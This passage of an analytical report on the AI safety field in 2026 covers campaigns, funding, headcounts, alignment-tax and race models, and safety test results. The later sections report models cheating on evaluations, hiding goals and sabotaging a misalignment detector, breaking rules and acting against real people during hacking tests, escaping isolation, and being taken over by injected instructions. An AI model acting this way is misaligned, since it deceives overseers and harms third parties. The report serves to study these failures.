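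In Florida the network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and publicly supported state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Public First can cite the wins of Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado and will both enter the House.

### Coordination, capture and a narrow base

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, accuses effective altruists of planning the campaign for a slowdown and using the Hugging Face incident, the July letter and Coxon's resignation to promote it. It traces ties between effective altruism and both nonprofits behind the letter, and reports that *The Wall Street Journal* published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his post appeared. Some of its other evidence is weak, such as who had an account on the movement's online forum.

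In Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and safety campaigners for advice. The timing is consistent with his account, since people often arrange an interview before an announcement. The newspaper shows that a network promoted these events, but promotion doesn't make a warning false, and campaigners didn't cause OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. Voters still have good reason to want to know who pays for a campaign.

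David Sacks has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, saying it spreads fear to win rules that hurt smaller rivals. His accusation gained some new support in September, when Amodei used his essay to ask for antitrust exemptions so that companies could coordinate a slowdown. Such an agreement could also protect the leading companies from competition. Microsoft's Satya Nadella, who supported much of the plan, warned against leaving control to a handful of companies.

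Mowshowitz replies that companies trying to profit from fear would not discourage their own staff from talking about extinction. A better reply is that many campaigners want things no AI company would choose. David Krueger, for example, told The Indian Express in *The AI safety debate* that regulation is not enough. He called for an immediate, indefinite moratorium on frontier development, which would hurt Anthropic and OpenAI more than almost anyone. The charge is most useful as a reason to read company proposals closely. It is harder to dismiss in the case of Public First because of where half the group's money came from.

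People inside the movement worry instead that it is too small and its members too similar. The March demonstrators were mostly men and nearly all white, and when 17 prominent experts were surveyed two years earlier about the community's mistakes, insularity was among their main complaints. One remedy is to campaign on jobs and surveillance as well as extinction, which would bring in more people but also more of the conflicting demands heard at the Pro-Human Assembly.

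Leicht sees the same narrowness in the movement's spending, and complains in *The Flood* that nearly all the money goes to a few Washington groups with one strategy. When Representatives Trahan and Obernolte proposed national safety rules that would override many state laws, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan, one of which ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. Leicht fears that such treatment will deter politicians who want to compromise. Supporters of the strategy can answer that waiting has brought better terms, since none of the three leading bills would now override stronger state laws. But none of those bills has passed, so the strategy could still fail.

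### Binding rules so far

Campaigners have succeeded mostly in the states, largely through insider work. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, was central to the passage of California's SB 53, according to a speaker's biography on Encode's website. The law can already affect companies that would otherwise ignore safety. When Musk's SpaceXAI released its model Grok 4.5 without any safety information, Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* noted that such an omission might, for the first time, have legal consequences.

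Campaigners also helped to preserve states' ability to pass such laws. In 2025 the Senate rejected a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, as Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) recounts. The ban's opponents, who did not have to agree on anything else, included child-safety groups, trade unions and right-wing populists.

California, New York and Illinois had passed their frontier AI laws before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so neither the July letter nor Coxon's resignation led to those laws. The measures that followed those two events were mostly voluntary, such as OpenAI's agreements with outside evaluators. The new local limits on data centres are binding, but they don't regulate what anyone does with a model.

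In September, Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating privately over a safety bill while OpenAI lobbied for national rules, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026). Congress has still not passed such a bill. It would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, a majority in the House and the president's signature, so opponents can block it at any of those stages.

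## Who does the work and who pays for it

The campaigners, lawyers, evaluators and engineers who do this work make up a small field. In September 2025 Stephen McAleese counted about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical AI safety work and 500 in non-technical work. His estimate for 2022 was 300 and 100. Two people who each spend half their working week on safety count as one FTE.

McAleese searched for organisations that work on AI safety, partly with an AI research tool. He then looked at team pages, LinkedIn and publications to guess how many people at each one worked on safety.

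### Problems with the count

McAleese posted two versions with slightly different totals. One has 620 technical and 489 non-technical FTEs, and the other has 604 and 500. The first version lists Apart Research twice, with 10 people and then with 40, but removing even the larger entry would lower the total by less than 4%.

The people missing from McAleese's count matter more. He gave Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI 10 FTEs, but a researcher there put its technical staff at about 18. Many academics work on safety at institutions that don't use the name, and he left out a number of Chinese groups. He also counted some people who probably don't belong. He gave Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence 25 FTEs, although one of its staff thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

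The growth rates also need checking. Technical work doubled in three years, or about 26% a year, which is fairly close to the 21% in McAleese's model. Non-technical work grew fivefold in the same period, or about 71% a year, while his model gives roughly 30%. At 30% a year, a non-technical field of 500 people in 2025 would have had about 228 in 2022, not 100.

Part of the gap arises because the model uses each organisation's 2025 staff count for every year since its founding. It therefore lists 30 technical safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. The model understates growth because it includes new organisations but not hiring at existing ones.

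The boundary of the field also seems to have moved. In 2022 McAleese defined AI safety as work to reduce existential risk, and readers told him that his non-technical figure was too high, with one suggesting about 55. He then cut his estimate for the Leverhulme Centre from 25 people to about four. The 2025 list includes the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which mostly study the present effects of AI. But some of the growth was real, since about 195 of the 489 non-technical FTEs were at organisations founded in 2023 or later. The true growth rate was probably between 30% and 71%.

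### How many people under each definition

McAleese's figures for AI companies look much too low beside a later count. McAleese's two lists have 105 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted about 373 people working on safety at the same companies, or 3.4% of their staff, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. But Olson didn't define "safety", so her number may include people who moderate content or write company policy.

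| Definition of AI safety | Who counts | Rough total |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | McAleese's technical list | 600 |
| Catastrophic-risk | Both of his lists | 1,100 |
| Catastrophic-risk, with Olson's company figure | The same, with 373 company staff instead of 105 | 1,400 |
| All-harms | The above, plus AI ethics researchers and trust-and-safety staff | Probably several thousand |
| Security | The British and American government institutes | 85 |

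The all-harms total is the least certain. Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship study found 4,564 people with at least two conference papers on safety or ethics, but many of them presumably spend most of their time on something else. Nobody seems to have counted the trust-and-safety staff. Government evaluators and regulators affect the total less. Without the British and American institutes and the European AI Office, McAleese's total falls by 135, to a little under 1,000.

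There doesn't seem to be a full count of people working in AI safety for 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Safety Spending at Scale* (2026) gives 2,000 to 3,500 people in AI safety research, but a check on the same site found that the source for this figure was describing people who work on all kinds of major AI risks. The field has very likely grown. LinkedIn reported in October that hiring demand for AI safety jobs had risen 91% in a year, according to Segye Ilbo's *성능 경쟁 커질수록 통제도 과제…‘AI 안전’ 인력 찾는 기업들*. That category includes policy and product work as well as research.

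Some new jobs are hard to classify under any definition. Marketing Brew's *AI brands are hiring to reshape narratives around safety* reported that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI advertised for someone to shape how it presents its safety work to the public. That person might help outsiders understand real research or mainly improve the company's image.

### How people get in

Most new researchers enter the field through fellowships, spending a few months on a project with an experienced mentor. An estimate from spring 2026 put the number of people completing technical research fellowships that year at 2,000 to 2,500, although many programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS, one of the most prestigious, reports that 80% of its fellows from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety and that 10% founded organisations in the field.

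MATS's placement rate can't be typical. If 80% of 2,000 fellows found full-time safety jobs, the field would gain 1,600 people in a year, more than McAleese counted in total. Some people complete several fellowships, and short or remote programmes probably place fewer of their graduates. MATS also chooses from very strong applicants, some of whom would have found safety jobs without it.

Another 15 to 20 fellowships prepare people for policy and governance, with perhaps several hundred graduates a year. At least a few of these left places empty despite having many applicants. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists courses and newer schemes for people changing careers, including one for senior security professionals and one in Washington for technical people moving into policy. Most of the programmes it lists do not require a doctorate or earlier publications in machine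 learning.

Employers complain of a shortage even though many people are trying to enter the field. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that the main shortage was of senior researchers who could supervise others. An organisation with money for ten juniors may have nobody to train them, so it hires only people who need little help. Employers also had trouble finding people with "research taste", the ability to choose a promising question and drop a bad one without being told.

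Experience inside government was the hardest qualification to find for governance jobs. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist or how officials make policy, and the interviewees thought people learn much of this only by working in government. MATS Research did fewer interviews about governance, so its evidence on this is more limited. It also runs a training programme and asks for donations in the same report, but its main finding does little to support training more juniors.

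AI may make the shortage worse. Experienced engineers notice when an AI agent has written bad code, while juniors often accept it. The employers expected that they would need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years, so it is unclear where the next senior researchers will come from.

One answer is to recruit people who are already senior in another field. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, is founding a Mathematical AI Safety Institute with a goal of 30 to 100 mathematicians by September 2027, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. These recruits would still have to learn AI safety, but they already know how to do research without supervision. Pay is another obstacle for employers outside the AI companies, since few charities or governments can match the $350,000 to $500,000 a year that Anthropic has advertised for alignment research jobs.

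### Where the money comes from

The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which Cari Tuna formed with her husband, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Manifund (2026), a nonprofit that tracks and makes grants, reports that Coefficient committed $351 million to technical safety, security and building the field in 2025. Coefficient is more than doubling its donations in 2026, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), and other large funders are growing even faster. Longview Philanthropy directed over $60 million in 2025, and the total on its website rose by $177 million in the first half of 2026.

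| Source | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million committed | More than double the year before |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million | About $177 million by June |
| Hewlett Foundation | – | $100 million over five years |
| British AI Security Institute | – | About $80 million |
| American government centre | – | $10 million |

Adding up the rows would not give an accurate total, because funders sometimes give to one another and a commitment may cover several years. The Hewlett Foundation (2026) will also spend part of its money on biotechnology and quantum computing.

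*A genealogy of AI safety* found that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as national institutes opened, and that investors had put about $268 million into safety startups. Governments may no longer be ahead, since Coefficient's commitments for 2025 were more than four times the British institute's yearly budget. However, Canada, Australia and the EU also pay for research.

Nobody outside the AI companies knows what they spend on safety. If Olson's 373 people all earned what Anthropic advertises for alignment researchers, their salaries would total $130 million to $190 million a year. That leaves out shares and computing power, which could easily cost more.

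There is no reliable split between technical and non-technical funding either. Manifund's *Trace*, a database of $2.8 billion in grants since 2003, relies mostly on AI to label what each grant was for, and Manifund warns that the labels may be wrong. The largest grants are easier to classify. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million, went to the technical research group Resolution, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026). MIRI's entire 2026 budget, mostly for non-technical work, was about $8 million. The gap between technical and non-technical work may therefore be much larger in funding than in staff, partly because technical researchers need expensive computers. These figures don't include campaign spending by groups such as Public First.

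ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent safety groups in China have almost no money, although the country has hundreds of billionaires. Chinese law puts charities under the leadership of the Communist Party, which wants them to deliver approved services rather than set their own agendas. That leaves most safety work to the state, universities and companies.

### The coming money

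Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and reached a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and the company plans to put 5% of its stock into a public benefit fund, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The company also matches employees' gifts of shares.

Little of this has reached charities yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, and the founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable, as Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* notes. The shares fell below the offer price within a week. Donors may also prefer global health or animal welfare to AI safety. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes.

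Even a small share of $40 billion would be hard to spend well. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants and that they would soon direct more than $1 billion a year, or $17 million to $33 million each. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money could take years to reach anyone. Coefficient, 80,000 Hours' main funder, has had trouble hiring grantmakers, so the warning also serves to recruit them, but Hazell's estimates support it.

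Through Project Tailwind, Coefficient is trying to create more organisations to fund. It offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation.

The money could also disappear. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading AI companies lost 80% of their value within two years. One commenter thought the chance of this was "not that low". Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another major donor, are heavily exposed to AI, so safety groups could lose several funders at once. A crash might also mean that dangerous AI was further away, which would make the loss less serious, but evaluators would still have to check existing models.

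### Paid by the people they watch

This money poses a particular problem for governance researchers, because the rules they recommend can change the value of a donor's shares. A researcher who hopes for another grant may avoid a subject without being told to.

In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) points out that Redwood Research, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents, relies on a $36 million grant from Coefficient. She argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on how much those companies are worth. In *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, Shultz (2026) objects to so much wealth going to people who share one philosophy.

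Coefficient has responded to the charge that it funds policy work to make money by separating the grants from the profits. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and in 2025 he and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit so that they wouldn't profit personally. In October 2026 Coefficient said that, by default, it and the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, donate any shares from their investments in AI companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. This is a good answer to the charge, but it doesn't cover Anthropic's employees, who may give to policy groups while most of their wealth is still in Anthropic shares.

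Defenders can also argue that shareholders who fund calls for strict regulation are acting against their own interests, because it would hurt AI companies. That is true of a moratorium, but a donor with Anthropic shares can fund work on audits and incident reports with little risk to their investment. If groups that rely on such donors stop asking for a moratorium, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether they did so because of the evidence or their funding.

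## Is the shortage one of knowledge or of will?

A donor with new money for AI safety can pay researchers to find better ways of making AI safe, or pay people to get companies and governments to use existing ones. If the main shortage is knowledge, even a company that tried as hard as it could to be safe would still build dangerous systems. If the main shortage is will, companies already know how to prevent much of the danger, and when they should slow down, but find doing so too expensive. McAleese's figures of 600 technical and 500 non-technical workers don't measure where one more person would help most.

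### The alignment tax

Paul Christiano described both shortages in terms of an "alignment tax", the performance, time or money a developer gives up to make a system aligned. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk in which Christiano credited Yudkowsky with the idea. LessWrong's *alignment tax* describes the two extremes. With no tax, an aligned system works as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all the performance, so people must choose between an unaligned AI and no benefit from AI at all. The actual tax is probably somewhere in between.

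Research can reduce the alignment tax, the performance a developer gives up to make a model aligned, while persuasion, coordination and law can make developers accept it. Suppose alignment lowers a model's performance by 30% and a company will accept a loss of only 10%. The company will produce an aligned model if a discovery cuts the loss to 10% or a law makes it accept 30%. One advantage of the discovery is that, once it is published, developers the law doesn't reach can use it too.

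Some discoveries take very little effort to use. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave a model hints about how to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on such tasks. The model learned to cheat, but it also began to hide its goals and sabotaged a tool for detecting misalignment. Strict warnings against cheating made this worse. When the instructions during training said that cheating was allowed, the deception and sabotage fell dramatically. Changing a few lines of instructions is easy, so developers had lacked only the knowledge. OpenAI's monitors, by contrast, need about a fifth as much computing power as the work they check, and somebody still has to agree to provide it.

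### Three things a developer needs

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes on his own behalf, divides the problem differently. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, he gives each developer a "capability frontier", the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a "safety range", the most powerful systems it could build and deploy safely. The developer has to keep its frontier inside its range, which takes three things:

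- **Safety progress** extends the range.
- **Risk evaluation** tells the developer how dangerous the next step would be.
- **Capability restraint** is the ability to stop when the next step would be unsafe.

Carlsmith compares developing AI to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a torch for seeing it, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the slime is gone.

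Risk evaluation involves both knowledge and will. A company may have no test that would reveal a danger, or it may have a warning and fail to act on it, as OpenAI did in the early summer of 2026. Knowledge, will and evaluation also depend on one another. A cautious company with poor tests will stop in the wrong places, and good tests are little use if the company will carry on whatever they find.

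Carlsmith's picture becomes more complicated with several developers, because each may take risks for fear that another will get ahead.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety teams would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so choosing more safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them.

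Suppose two teams have *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, so each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and neither knows how capable either of them is. Both start at a safety level of 0.9. If one cuts its level to 0.89, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Winning is worth 0.9 more to it than losing, so it gains 0.009. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the cut raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss for both teams, so both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the two are equal.

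The chance of disaster is then 50%. Both teams would have been better off if both had stayed at full safety, but doing so alone would have put either team at a disadvantage. With *n* teams, the risk is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

The alignment tax can be added to the model as the speed a team loses for each unit of safety. If research halves that loss, the effect is the same as doubling *µ*. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to that change and two others, under different assumptions about how much the teams know about one another.

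| Risk of disaster | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, as above | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Research halves the tax | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Diplomacy halves the enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| A third team joins | 67% | 75% | 75% |

Here, halving the tax does at least as much good as halving the enmity. That supports spending on research, provided every team gets the cheaper method and halving the tax is no harder than halving the enmity. The table also shows that teams take more risks when they know more about capabilities. But a later study, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024), found that information can reduce or increase risk-taking, since rivals may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. It also found that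 races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

### How safety research can raise the risk

In *Racing to the Precipice*, making safety easier to achieve never does harm. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary paper about rival states, got a different result by letting the competitors wait. In each period a state can use the most powerful version of a technology that it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, if it has one, or wait and learn more. A state that learns enough can eventually use the technology with no risk of disaster.

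In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is fairly low, at 0.3, and one state starts ahead of the other. The weaker version of the technology has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. The table varies the danger of the most powerful version. The paper describes what the states do, and the total risks follow from the other numbers it gives.

| Risk per use of the most powerful version | What the states do | Total risk of disaster |
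|---|---|---|
| 25% | Both wait, and use the weaker version if they draw level | 4% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits; both use the most powerful one if they draw level | 9% |
| 15% | Both use their most powerful version at once | 16% |
| 10% | The same | 11% |

Research that cuts the risk per use from 25% to 15% quadruples the total risk. The states change their behaviour when the risk per use falls to about 20%, and again at about 17%. Below 17% they are already using the most powerful version all the time, so any further reduction makes everyone safer.

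Safety research backfires in this way when a competitor was holding back because of the danger, and the research makes the technology safe enough to tempt that competitor but not safe enough to offset the extra use. Bitter rivals are less likely to have been holding back, so research is more likely to help them. For evenly matched states, Stafford and colleagues prove that research backfires if the weaker version of the technology is safe enough and works moderately well. They suggest that researchers sometimes study how to make the weaker version safer, or wait to share a partial result until it would greatly reduce the danger.

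This mostly doesn't describe AI companies, because they usually release their best models soon after building them. OpenAI's delays in 2026 were exceptions and lasted weeks. So better safety methods should reduce the risk from chatbots and programming agents. The result is more worrying for uses that people still avoid. Stafford and colleagues give the example of fully autonomous weapons, which the major military powers have not deployed for fear of horrific mistakes. AI research without human supervision may be another example, since OpenAI's rules would require a halt if a model could do it.

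### Models that cheat

Neither race can show how large the alignment tax is or how much of it companies would accept. Tests for cheating give some idea, because no company wants a product that fakes its work.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked five models from OpenAI and Anthropic to hack into simulated computers and find hidden strings of characters, within set rules. All five tried to break the rules, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that when asked afterwards, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not cheat clearly more or less often, so developers can't expect the problem to disappear as models improve. AISI thinks the details of training matter a great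 deal. It also warns that the behaviour may not be easy to train away, since people first reported it in leading models more than a year ago.

In another AISI test, agents went beyond the simulation in 10 of 122 attempts at one hacking challenge, taking unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) reproduces the count of 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the companies' hacking filters, so ordinary customers would not have encountered these conditions.

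The Center for AI Safety's CheatBench tests whether models cheat by leaving a shortcut, such as a finished answer, where they will come across it. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reports that cheating rates in September ranged from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6. One of Anthropic's Opus models had failed seven times to design a protein when it found a file of another agent's designs. It wrote that copying them would be wrong, and then opened the file. The model evidently knew the rule already, but its developers lacked a reliable way to make it act on what it knew.

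These results are good evidence of a shortage of knowledge, because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models still cheat even though both companies have safety teams and a strong commercial reason to stop it.

The differences between developers are the evidence for a shortage of will. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published a tracker of its own tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Anthropic's two best models were at 4.1% and Grok 4.7 was at 50.9%. If one company can get below 1%, those above 50% could presumably do much better.

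But the makers' effort alone doesn't explain the differences between the models. Google did best on another of Gray Swan's tests, in which attackers hide malicious instructions in material that a model reads. Within 15 attempts, the attackers took over Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for one of Nvidia's open models. A company that didn't care about safety would be unlikely to lead on that test. OpenAI may also know things about preventing cheating that it hasn't shared, in which case Google lacks knowledge that already exists.

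Even a 0.8% cheating rate isn't negligible, because an agent with 1,000 chances to cheat in a day would cheat eight times. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's advice that developers should aim for a rate "very close to 0%".

Some remedies take so little effort that failing to use them looks like carelessness. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew in *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes manage the problem of models cheating. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of how AI agents fail, reports that training aimed specifically at safety made agents much less vulnerable than would be expected from greater general ability, and calls this grounds for cautious optimism.

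### Whether the scores measure safety

All of this assumes that a better score means a safer model. Ren and colleagues cast doubt on that in 2024 by finding that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with general ability. MT-Bench scores correlated 78.7% with ability and 79.8% with the computing power used in training. Ability tests correlate with one another at only 67.5% on average, so MT-Bench behaved like another ability test. They also found that people can't easily predict which safety benchmarks will have this problem, and recommended reporting each new benchmark's correlation with ability.

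Safetywashing makes it harder to tell whether the shortage is one of knowledge or of will, because a score that improves only because the model is bigger can look like the result of a discovery or extra effort. This criticism largely doesn't apply to AISI's results on cheating, because they showed no clear trend with model ability.

Another problem, found in later work, is that safety tests often disagree. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for agents on up to 22 models. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to decide whether records of an agent's behaviour are safe. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690, more than five of the 21 models with valid results, because 52.7% of the records are unsafe and the scoring formula gives no direct credit for recognising a safe one.

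Three of the benchmarks ranked the same 18 models in different orders. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best score on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the safe records as safe. It may have done well on AgentHarm partly because it was too weak to finish the tasks, which would be the reverse of safetywashing. Wang and colleagues point out that results from tests of different behaviour needn't agree, but a buyer who relies on a single "safety score" could choose a different model depending on the test.

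*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found a similar pattern across 56 benchmarks. Tests of the same ability ranked models consistently, but tests meant to measure the same safety trait (refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content) often did not, and some pairs were negatively correlated. Safety may have more parts than ability does. Either way, one low rate of cheating doesn't prove that a company knows how to make AI safe. Astra's rate was 48.2% on CheatBench in September, and a later version's was 0.8% on Gray Swan's tests in December. OpenAI may have improved the model a great deal, but the two tests also measure different things, because CheatBench doesn't expressly forbid the shortcuts it offers.

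### Whether alignment is easier than people feared

Some researchers think the shortage of knowledge is nearly over. Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment research.

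One of their reasons is that language models learn from human writing, so they understand human values fairly well before anyone tries to align them. In 2019 researchers worried about systems like AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. Another reason is that progress has been gradual. Garriga-Alonso argues that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from each failure, because no single new model will give its owner a decisive advantage. If that is right, the real race is also much less dangerous than the one Armstrong and colleagues described, in which everything depends on the first powerful AI.

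The July incident fits this argument fairly well, since the agents did modest damage and OpenAI learned from it. But another model got past OpenAI's isolation two months later, and the argument works only while failures stay small.

The critics include alignment researchers. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because no model is really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt has found that methods for supervising AI with other AI work better than he expected, but he thinks a lot will break down once models are far beyond human ability. David Krueger objects in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that developers can't show a model is aligned, so their optimism rests on their own impressions.

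Greenblatt and Stuart Russell both stress the role of will. Greenblatt has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%, and he thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. Russell believes that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation, because they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the level of risk people accept from nuclear reactors.

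The evidence from 2026 suggests that developers of the models people use now lack will more than knowledge. They could have prevented many recent incidents with methods they already had, and the gap between the best and worst developers is very wide. For systems much more capable than people, the greater shortage is probably of knowledge. Nobody has tested today's methods on such a system, and even the optimists' argument about repeated failures depends on people being able to correct the system after it fails.

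### Stopping or leading

People who want to stop AI development and people who want careful developers to stay ahead disagree mainly about how long the missing knowledge will take to find. MIRI thinks it could take decades and that only a halt would leave enough time for the research, so it spends most of its money on building the will to halt. Carlsmith describes the strategy of MIRI's leaders as a global pause, followed by work on making people smart enough to solve alignment. He doubts that these smarter people would be safe just because they were human, since ordinary human motives seem safe largely because other people limit what any one person can do.

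A pause also has to help with what comes after it. Carlsmith calls a pause a "waystation" and thinks a good one makes the rest of the route clearly easier. If nobody did alignment research during a pause, the same shortage of knowledge would remain at the end, and countries might be more impatient by then.

Those who want a careful company to lead AI development expect AI to supply the missing knowledge. The company would first build roughly human-level AI researchers, set them to work on alignment, and use its lead to finish that work before building anything more powerful. An essay on Anthropic's alignment blog defends a related approach that relies on trial and error with half a dozen or so independent safeguards, or "bumpers". The essay acknowledges that developers would largely give up on proving their systems safe, and that repeated use could make the tests less effective. It argues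 for the approach anyway, on the grounds that AI will probably keep improving quickly.

The races suggest how large a lead a careful company would need. In *Racing to the Precipice*, if all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity. A lead of 0.3 with an enmity of 1 gives a safety level of 0.3, or a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity raises the safety level to 0.6. So the same lead gives much more safety among companies that trust one another, and a campaign to beat a hated rival may undo the safety that the lead was meant to provide.

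Stafford and colleagues also found that a competitor somewhat behind is tempted to gamble if enmity between the rivals is high and its technology works fairly well. A competitor with little chance of winning tends to wait, and one that has drawn level can win without taking the greatest risks. Leading companies are seldom more than months apart, so a race with a modest gap may describe them better than one with a comfortable lead.

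Rivals can also slow a race without everybody stopping. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides benefit from keeping the pact, so no world authority has to enforce it. When the prize for winning is large, though, whether such a pact can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

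Both main plans need knowledge as well as will. A halt needs inspectors who can tell what chips are doing, and a plan that relies on the leading developer needs tests good enough to show when it must use its lead to slow down. Neither plan would prevent every catastrophe, because an aligned AI could still obey a dictator.

### What would settle it

If OpenAI published how it reduced cheating to 0.8%, researchers could use Gray Swan's tracker to test whether other developers lack knowledge or will. If those developers used the method and their rates fell, they had lacked knowledge that OpenAI had. If they could afford the method but didn't use it, they lacked will. If they used it and their models still cheated in half the runs, the problem would be harder than OpenAI's result suggests.

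Outsiders should also test finished models with tasks that no developer has seen. A rate that stayed below 1% on these tests and in ordinary use by customers would be strong evidence that OpenAI knows how to prevent this fault. A jump to 40% would suggest that the company had mostly taught its model to behave well on familiar tests.

Pauses can serve as experiments too. If independent evaluators tested a model before and after a company spent three extra months on safety, they could measure how much safer the model had become. A large improvement would mean that companies had been releasing models too early. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came close to this, but the company designed and ran most of the tests itself.

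The hardest thing to test is whether people could supervise a system more capable than they are. Researchers already build "model organisms", models they deliberately make misaligned to study the fault. One team could hide a fault in a very capable model and ask another team, helped only by weaker models, to find it. If the second team usually found it when given plenty of time and computing power, companies would mainly need the will to provide both. If it kept failing, extra effort by companies would not be enough, and the case for a halt would be much stronger.
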